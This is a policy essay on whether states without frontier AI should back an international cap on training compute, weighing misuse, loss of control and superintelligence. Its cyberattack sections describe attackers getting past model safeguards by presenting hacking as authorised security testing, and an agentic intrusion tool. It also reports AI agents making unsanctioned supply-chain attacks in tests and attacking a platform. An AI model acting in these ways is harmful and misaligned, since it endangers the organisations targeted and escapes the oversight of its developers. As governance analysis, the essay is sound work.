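# Which AI capabilities states without frontier models have an interest in capping

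## States without frontier AI and what a training cap would limit

Companies in the United States and China train the world's frontier AI models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The other 190 or so states use the models these companies release and bear part of the danger, since a cyberattack prepared with an American model or an accident with a Chinese one can cause harm anywhere. These states have little say in how the companies train their models.

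One proposed remedy is an international limit on training. Researchers have drafted several agreements of this kind, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. A government with no frontier developer of its own has to decide which danger is serious enough, for a country in its position, to justify such a limit. The candidates are misuse by criminals and terrorists, loss of human control over AI, and superintelligence as such, and they lead to different treaties.

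### Who these states are

A non-frontier state is one in which no developer trains frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate how a model is built, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some influence over how companies deploy it. Middle powers are therefore a subset of non-frontier states. Other writers had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped that condition because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in their sample.

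The test for a frontier developer comes from a California statute, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026 and on published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above that threshold. France and Canada come close. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold. South Korea also has an AI industry of some size. According to its science ministry, whose count Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) repeats, Korean developers produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, though none matches the best American or Chinese systems.

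Non-frontier states differ widely in how much leverage they have and what they would lose under a cap. The states that supply the chip industry probably have the most leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and two of the three firms that make high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean (the third, Micron, is American). Japan supplies materials, wafers and production equipment. Any cap that relies on tracking chips needs these governments' cooperation. A cap could also reduce their sales, because frontier developers buy many of the chips.

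The European Union and the United Kingdom use their rules and markets as leverage. EU law places duties on the providers of large general-purpose models, and the EU's AI Office can restrict such a model's availability or order its withdrawal. Britain has no comparable power over developers, but it tests their models by agreement with them. The strength of the European position in practice is disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

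The United Arab Emirates provides land, electricity and capital for data centres, which it fills with American-designed chips. A training cap would affect the country through these data centres, because inspectors would have to monitor any large cluster, whoever owned it.

India, Brazil and Nigeria have about 1.9 billion people between them and modest AI industries for their size. Their influence comes from their future users and their votes at international meetings. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments, the more pressing half of AI policy is getting a fair share of the benefits: computing power, skills, and models that work in local languages. It would be hard to persuade Nigeria or Brazil to accept a cap that looked likely to delay those benefits.

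Most of the world's states have none of these assets, and their stake is mainly their exposure to AI. They buy little, host little and make no chips, and they are often absent when others write the rules. The eleven non-member states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty included none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

The groups overlap. South Korea, for example, makes memory chips, writes binding AI law and trains its own models. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", meaning that they have enough technical capacity and diplomatic room to mediate between the United States and China.

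### How a training-compute cap works

A training-compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the number of operations that anyone may use to train one model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. For large language models engineers use a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula.

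Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the legal threshold of 10^25 at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, but below South Korea's legal threshold of 10^26. If a treaty capped training at 10^25 operations, the developer could comply by halving both the parameters and the text, which would cut the compute to a quarter. The formula is rough. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these only the active parameters count. The formula also leaves out much of the training by trial and reward that now follows the initial training on text.

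*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about sixteen weeks to perform 10^26. A site with that many chips draws about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

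Most designs limit training and leave use alone because training takes far more chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a handful. Under a working cap as the paper describes it, states would prohibit training runs above the threshold, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory so that none go elsewhere. They would also restrict research that would make the threshold useless, and let foreign inspectors check all of these measures. People could still run existing models.

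Some states without frontier AI may soon have enough computing power to reach a training cap. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if each chip performed no better than the older H100, the cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Nothing indicates that Noetra intends a run of that size, but a cap at 10^26 would apply to Japan as well as to the two frontier powers.

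### Why compute is only a proxy

Governments want to limit what models can do, and compute is a stand-in that inspectors can measure. The Berkeley draft acknowledges that limiting capability directly would be preferable and calls compute an "available proxy". As developers find better training methods, a given ability takes less compute to reach. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous ability needs 10^26 operations today, a run of 10^25 could reach it in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate.

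Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that a rule based only on a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June 2026.

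The disclosure weakens the test that Schwab and colleagues use. Mistral falls below 10^26, but so do most of the year's Claude models, and Anthropic is clearly a frontier developer. The classification of countries still holds, because one model above the threshold is enough and "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to be above it. But a figure below 10^26 is no longer much evidence of how capable a model is.

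The figure's implications for treaties are less settled. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took it as very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and guessed that a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. That number is an outsider's guess, but the compute needed for dangerous abilities is the right quantity to debate.

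Developers can also raise a model's abilities without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways: letting a finished model work longer on each problem, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

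A cap on single training runs would not limit the compute used for experiments, and experiments are where better methods come from. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling the compute for experiments while holding labour fixed speeds progress by about 37%. Tadepalli's main result is that less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from AI doing the research, which favours rules that limit research compute. The exponents are one analyst's choice, though Tadepalli maintains that the main result does not depend on them.

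A training cap written as a fixed number becomes less effective each year unless the parties lower it or hold back the research. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the number of actors able to breach an agreement grows as the threshold falls. A cap that at first affects a few companies in two countries eventually affects laboratories in Paris, Toronto, Seoul and Tokyo as it is lowered.

### Three things a cap could be for

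The ability that a cap is meant to keep any model from reaching is its capability target.

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The usual examples are cyberattacks and CBRN uplift, which Schwab and colleagues define as AI significantly increasing the ability of states or others to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A cap would target a particular kind of help, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon.

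Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Schwab and colleagues include systems that resist human oversight and systems that recursively self-improve, meaning that they design and develop their own successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as a point the company has not reached, and warns that reaching it might raise the risk of humans losing control. A cap aimed at preventing loss of control would try to limit training before models can take over AI research.

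Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all tasks. States without frontier models have reason to treat it as a separate target for a cap even if its makers can control it. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the owner could overrule every other state.

The choice among these determines how high the cap is set, which developers it limits first and why a government would agree to it. A cap meant to prevent misuse has to be low and keep falling. Much of the harm begins once a model reaches a fixed level of ability, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers on small budgets may eventually reach that level too, so limits on compute only delay them. A low cap would restrict mid-sized developers such as Mistral and Cohere at nearly the same time as the American and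 Chinese giants, along with anyone who publishes open-weight models, which other people can download and run. Governments would join to protect their own hospitals, banks and cities, but would give up part of their own industry.

A training cap meant to prevent loss of control would be set near the level of today's most capable models, because those are the closest to doing AI research unaided. It would first restrict a handful of laboratories in the United States and China, and it would probably have to cover their experiments as well as their largest training runs. States without frontier models have reason to join because their own laws cannot prevent an accident in a foreign laboratory.

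A ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence could in principle be set above every existing model. Non-frontier states would then give up nothing for some years, and they would have a reason to support the cap that doesn't apply to the other targets, which is concern about their standing relative to whoever builds superintelligence first. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence takes. Barnett wants restraint to cover weaker systems too, if they could speed the development of dangerous successors, and the Berkeley draft sets its ceiling below the expected danger level to leave a margin for better methods. A government that signs such a treaty expecting it to restrict only the United States and China could find that it restricts its own laboratories from the first day.

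## The case for capping capabilities that criminals and terrorists could use

A cap low enough to limit misuse would eliminate part of some countries' own AI industries, and their governments would accept that only to avoid a serious harm. There is a good case that misuse is such a harm, because it has already begun. During 2026, attackers used AI against government bodies, banks and health-care organisations in countries that train no frontier models.

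### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many of the attacks ran on Artex, a free tool that a Chinese security engineer published in August. Artex connects to almost any language model and directs it through an intrusion. According to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a main agent (an AI program that pursues a goal with little supervision) coordinates other agents that plan and carry out the work. The FBI warned that some intruders went from first targeting a system to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical skill can attack several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and withdrew the code, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. By early December, the FBI saw a shift to largely automated attacks (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX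 shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in a blog post by Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. But the agency also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency did not quantify the rise. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

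These statements don't fit easily with what officials said at the start of the same month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were by then fixing flaws at a record rate, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The increase may have come very late in the year, or AI may mostly have taken over attacks that people would have made anyway, but outsiders can't tell without a published count.

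The best-known British case is the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. On 26 November the department took its online services down as a precaution, though payments continued. Burnham first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. His office kept to the weaker wording. The government had not described what the AI did, named a suspect or said which agency made the assessment, according to Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026). The department had found no evidence of lost customer data. The online platform for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, returned after six days, but pension and disability services were still offline on 2 December, according to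 AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) mentions that Canada made a similar claim about a breach of its export-permit system.

Japan has better numbers, because companies there must report a leak of personal data to a national commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first sixteen days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the September figure as 303, so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. The 2,094 reports since April already far exceeded the 1,256 for the whole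 previous fiscal year.

The Japanese count is a rough measure of AI-assisted attacks. It records when a breach was discovered, which may be long after the break-in. One intrusion at a cloud provider can inflate the count by leading many customers to file reports, while excluding financial and telecommunications firms lowers it. The widely repeated total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts the same person again for each incident. Many of these breaches are only assumed to involve AI. Their timing fits the spread of Artex, but no breakdown separates the attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

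The strongest evidence of how attackers used AI comes from servers they left open. The American security company CrowdStrike examined the servers of four groups active between May and August and found which models they had used. Most were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the rest were open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relies on WIRED's account, reports that the victims included health-care organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia. Two of the groups showed less technical skill than the others but still broke into several targets.

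In October CrowdStrike traced an espionage campaign by a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group ran Artex on DeepSeek and a second commercial model. In eleven days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least fourteen countries, mainly foreign ministries and other government bodies. KIberblick reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine organisations.

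### Why such a state might put misuse first

Brazil and Argentina had no say in how Anthropic or DeepSeek trained the models used in these attacks, and could not have made the companies add safeguards before release. Brazilian and Argentine police can pursue the attackers, but they probably can't arrest some of them. One of the four groups worked in Chinese, one in Indonesian, one in Russian, and one in Spanish and English. Capping what the models can do would protect a country even if its police could not catch the attackers.

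Weak defences should make the exposure worse. Artex is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old software, and a poor ministry has more of these and fewer people watching them. AI also removes some accidental protection. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* describes how the Japanese language once made the country's companies hard targets for foreign hackers. Small language communities elsewhere presumably had the same protection and are losing it too. It is still an inference that losses fall hardest on weakly defended states. Comparative figures are hard to find, partly because ministries can't report intrusions they don't detect.

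Caps aimed at misuse may also be the easiest to negotiate, since criminals threaten the United States and China too. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that the two powers seem to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models from malign actors, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough for cooperation. But this would restrict access to models without requiring anyone to train smaller ones, and a cautious supplier could easily extend the restriction to whole countries whose security it distrusts.

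The gravest form of misuse is help with biological or chemical weapons. Greminger lists easier access to them among the dangers of unregulated AI but describes no case. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give people with little training significant help with such weapons, but it could not rule this out. The argument for a cap therefore depends more on how severe an attack could be than on a record of attacks. One successful release of a contagious agent could kill people in countries with no connection to the model, the attacker or the target, and countries with weak health systems would cope worst.

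### From the harm to a training cap

A government can accept all of this and still doubt that a limit on training is the remedy. The attackers of 2026 used finished models. Even if every state signed a training cap tomorrow, attackers would still have the models they used in October, because the cap would leave existing models in use and nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

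The benefit of a cap would come from preventing attacks that better models would later make possible, and there are signs of what those could be. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models recently solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that such progress alters the risk for every organisation. Preventing criminals from getting that ability would be very valuable. But models that have it already exist, and a limit on compute would only delay other developers from catching up, so its value would depend on how well governments used the delay.

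A cap aimed at criminals would also do little to stop spies. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI. China could comply fully with a training cap while its intelligence services kept attacking foreign ministries with models below the cap.

### Cheaper remedies

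A government can start improving its defences alone, whereas a cap needs the consent of both frontier powers. A ministry can patch its software, close unused accounts and take old systems off the internet this month. The NCSC's finding that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen is the strongest evidence against the misuse case. The agency blames years of "tech on the cheap" for Britain's exposure, and in NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) it asks for urgent investment in resilience. The FBI recommends having a person approve payments and using systems that automatically isolate infected machines. These measures also protect against attackers who don't use AI. Current attack tools are noisy and so fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

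The British government has admitted that it cannot meet its target of securing all public bodies against known vulnerabilities by 2030, and a country with only a handful of security specialists would take longer.

Safeguards inside the models have done less well. All four groups that CrowdStrike studied got past them, often by telling the model that the work was authorised security testing. A rule on deployment could address that trick by making providers check who a customer is before their models help with hacking. Providers can also watch for abuse and close accounts. Thieves would get around some of this. Amazon found attackers stealing credentials for AI models and using them to pay for the search for more credentials. Such rules also apply only where a company runs the model, so they don't reach a criminal who has downloaded one, and attackers seem to know this. In the Artex installations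 that the FBI analysed, DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable, cheap and had no observable guardrails when the user framed the task as a security test.

Safeguards and deployment rules therefore leave a gap, mostly because of open-weight models. This gap is the best argument for capping capabilities at the training stage.

### Defenders need capable models too

AI systems that can find software flaws for criminals can also find them for the software's owners. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that AI is helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The maintainers of Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Britain is also building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would look for and repair weaknesses across government networks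 and critical infrastructure.

At present, AI helps attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a post in which Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in worked, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. Defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender acts on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Someone has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence to human speed.

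Chismon's argument can support a cap. If defence is behind but catching up, limiting attackers' models for a few years would give defenders time to make autonomous repair safe. But a cap would also limit defenders' models. A government with access to the best American models can now search its own systems with something stronger than the cheap models most Artex users choose. Under a fixed cap, that lead would shrink, because the strongest models would improve slowly or not at all while developers below the cap kept gaining from better methods. A cap therefore helps defenders only if they need time to organise, and it hurts them if they depend on having the better model.

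### The conflict with open-weight models

Attackers like open-weight models because they are cheap and nobody can switch them off, and governments and companies outside the United States and China like them for the same reasons. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep using it whatever its relations with the supplier's government. The American cut-off of foreign access in June 2026 showed why this matters. Local developers can also adapt such a model to their own language and laws without asking permission.

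The Artex attackers mostly chose models near the cheap end of the market, so a cap on only the largest training runs would not have affected them. To prevent such misuse, a cap would have to be low enough to block the successors of DeepSeek Flash, and it would then also block the successors of nearly every open-weight model that a hospital in Nairobi or a start-up in Jakarta might want to use. Criminals and the hospital would both keep the old versions, but the hospital would have to get its next upgrade from whichever companies were still allowed to sell better models.

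If a treaty capping misuse exempted models that stay on a company's own servers, the market would pass to the American laboratories. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. A cap with this exemption would remove that competition, and governments in Africa or Southeast Asia would have reason to wonder whether safety was its only purpose. If the treaty had no exemptions, everyone, including defenders, would equally lose access to better models.

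A narrower rule could leave training unrestricted and forbid developers to publish the weights of models that tests show to have dangerous abilities. It would restrict developers less than a training cap and would still permit most open models. But it would not have stopped the attackers from using the closed Claude models between May and August. It would also be hard to decide which models are too dangerous to publish because of their cyberattack abilities, since the dangerous skill is nearly the same as the useful one.

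### Two states compared

Misuse gives a state much like Britain little reason to want a training cap. Such a state has a capable cyber agency, tests frontier models before most people can use them, and can buy the best ones for its defenders. It still suffers attacks, as the closed benefits site showed, but its remaining problem is mostly neglected maintenance. A cap wouldn't fix that, and it would reduce the state's lead over attackers.

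The second state has a small incident-response team, ministries running old software and no contract with an American laboratory. Better attack models would hurt it more, because it has no means of countering them. An example with invented numbers shows how far that supports a cap. In this example, attackers make 1,000 serious attempts on the country each year and 100 succeed. Within two years, better models would double the yearly successes to 200, while a perfectly effective cap would hold them at 100. The example also assumes that basic security measures would stop 70% of the attacks that now get through, a cautious figure compared with the NCSC's "nearly everything".

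| Successful attacks a year | No cap | Perfect cap |
|---|---|---|
| Present defences | 200 | 100 |
| Basic security in place | 60 | 30 |

The cap alone prevents 100 successful attacks, while basic security alone prevents 140. Once basic security is in place, adding the cap prevents only 30 more. The cap therefore looks most attractive to a government that cannot improve its defences, and foreign money and training for its cyber team would weaken the case further. These figures also overstate the cap's benefit, because they assume it works perfectly and leave out the loss of future open-weight models. This state depends on those models more than the first does, so it would give up the most independence under a misuse cap, although it would also gain the most security.

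If the second state could get defensive help and early access to strong models for its security team, it would do better to ask for those than for a low cap. If it can get neither and makes little use of open models, a low cap may be reasonable, provided that the United States and China would accept it.

A delay of two or three years would be worth much more against biological weapons, because a government can't protect its population with a software patch, vaccines take time even in rich countries, and a single successful attack could do more harm than every cyberattack in the table. The dangerous ability is also more specific, so governments could try to restrict it directly, by requiring developers to test for it and to withhold models that have it. Hardly any government has yet banned such abilities even at home. A treaty covering only help with biological weapons would protect the second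 state against the worst case and leave most open-weight models available.

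## The case for capping AI that could escape human control

A government can defend itself against criminals who use AI by patching its software and watching its networks, but it can do much less about an AI system that even its developer cannot direct or stop. The case for capping AI that could escape human control starts from this weakness. It concerns what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it.

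### Who runs the risk and who decides

The argument for a cap is that loss of control would harm every state, wherever it started, while a few laboratories, and the two governments able to restrain them, decide how much of that risk to run. A state without frontier models can't lower the risk through its own precautions, so it would gain from a limit that binds the leaders in AI.

The claim that everyone would suffer is most convincing for the extreme cases. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American race to superintelligence. Its advocates assume that superintelligence would overpower a great power's armed forces. If so, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it, and presumably of every weaker state as well. The harm from smaller failures is more local. AI systems under test have already attacked real targets outside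 the test, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A government worried only about accidents of that size can use much the same remedies as it uses against criminals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. That claim is hard to dispute. He means it as reassurance, since he thinks good choices can make the risks very small, but it is less reassuring in countries like Peru and Bangladesh, where nobody makes those choices. Amodei also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He may be right, but Peruvians had no say in whether to accept the risks of continuing without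 a pause.

National precautions fail because much of the danger arises before a model reaches the market. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about a British government letter, notes that companies use their most capable models internally for months before outsiders get access, while European rules mostly apply on release. A country could refuse every American and Chinese model and still suffer from an accident inside a laboratory. Britain is better placed than most countries because it tests many models before release, but after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, a UK Parliament committee asked ministers whether the companies' voluntary commitments are still enough.

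This premise is slightly too strong. A state can fund safety research, as Britain does, and can protect its power grid well enough to limit the damage from a smaller accident. But neither step gives it a say in what a Californian laboratory trains next.

### When a cap is worth its price

A limit on training also delays whatever good the next models would have done. A state gains from a cap when

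fall in probability of catastrophe × its loss > its share of the benefits × benefits delayed

The fall in probability is how much the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe, which may be much smaller than the chance itself. If the chance is 5% without a cap and 4% with one, the fall is one percentage point. A cap that only postponed the same accident would lower the probability very little, so the fall depends on whether researchers use the extra time to find better methods of control. "Benefits delayed" means what the whole world loses because medicines, economic growth and other benefits arrive later.

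The numbers in this example are invented. The cap lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, a catastrophe costs each country twenty years of its income, and the delay costs the world $20 trillion. The leading country earns a quarter of world income but would collect half the benefits of new AI, because its companies sell the models. The non-frontier state earns 0.5% of world income and would collect 0.3% of the benefits.

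| | Non-frontier state | Leader | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $600 billion | $30 trillion | $120 trillion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $12 trillion | $600 trillion | $2,400 trillion |
| Expected loss the cap prevents | $120 billion | $6 trillion | $24 trillion |
| Benefits given up | $60 billion | $10 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Smallest fall in probability that justifies the cap | 0.5 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

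The non-frontier state should sign and the leader should refuse, although the cap would be good for the world as a whole. The leader refuses because of an externality: it counts only $6 trillion of the $24 trillion in expected losses but bears half the cost of delay.

The two states disagree only because of how the benefits are divided. Each loses the same amount in a catastrophe, relative to its size. If the leader collected only a quarter of the benefits, in line with its income, it would give up $5 trillion to avoid $6 trillion in losses and would want the cap too. The non-frontier state would no longer want the cap if its share of the benefits rose above 0.6%, or if the cap lowered the probability of catastrophe by less than half a percentage point.

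The last row of the table shows that a non-frontier state wants the cap and the leader doesn't if the cap lowers the probability by between 0.5 and 1.7 points. Both want it if the reduction is larger, and neither does if it is smaller.

The range also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. The worse it would be, the more likely the non-frontier state and the leader are to agree on a cap. Twenty years of income is a low estimate of the loss if everyone in a country died. If the loss is valued at a hundred years of income, a cap needs to lower the risk by only 0.1 points for the non-frontier state to favor it, and by about 0.33 points for the leader to do so.

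Katzke and Futerman think restraint is already in the leading states' real interests. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each power would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were certain the other was holding back. If Katzke and Futerman are right, Washington and Beijing mainly need a way to check on each other, and other states would be asking them for something they already want. But their paper takes its premises from advocates of racing, including that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. A leading state that expects mostly commercial gains and thinks the danger is small is in the position shown in the table.

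### The British letter

Nobody can directly measure how much a cap would lower the probability of catastrophe. Governments instead cite indirect evidence about how well safety methods work and how quickly AI is taking over the work of building AI.

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the directors of the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also thought that AI self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times reports that Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current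 course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. In response, Burnham wants a G20 agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact.

A lack of evidence that safety methods will work is weaker than evidence that they will fail, and the conclusion Burnham quoted gives no probability that a finance ministry could use in the inequality. Still, the letter probably deserves more weight from other governments than a company's warning would, because the institute has no models to sell and has tested the leading ones itself.

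According to Turing Post, OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and says it cannot assume that safety work will keep up.

### How much of the research AI now does

The letter also cites figures from the companies. Anthropic reports that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. According to ai-monitor, the agents finish almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help.

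Figures like these measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If people at Anthropic kept working at their old pace and AI added enough work to make up 26% of the new total, output would be about 1.35 times the old level. For research to go twice as fast, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have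 been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up could be smaller in research without them.

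Outsiders also can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the assessment. He calls the report commissioned, describes METR as close to the industry it monitors, and points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR says it took no payment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Salvaggio's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators would publish a range that goes almost down to no acceleration.

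The share due to AI is also in dispute. In Tadepalli's model of research progress, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, well below METR's guess. Even if METR is right, today's models are not necessarily dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

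A doubling now also doesn't mean another doubling next year. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* gives reasons why automated research could slow down as well as speed up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* summarises a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far the automation could go.

### Nobody agrees on the size of the risk

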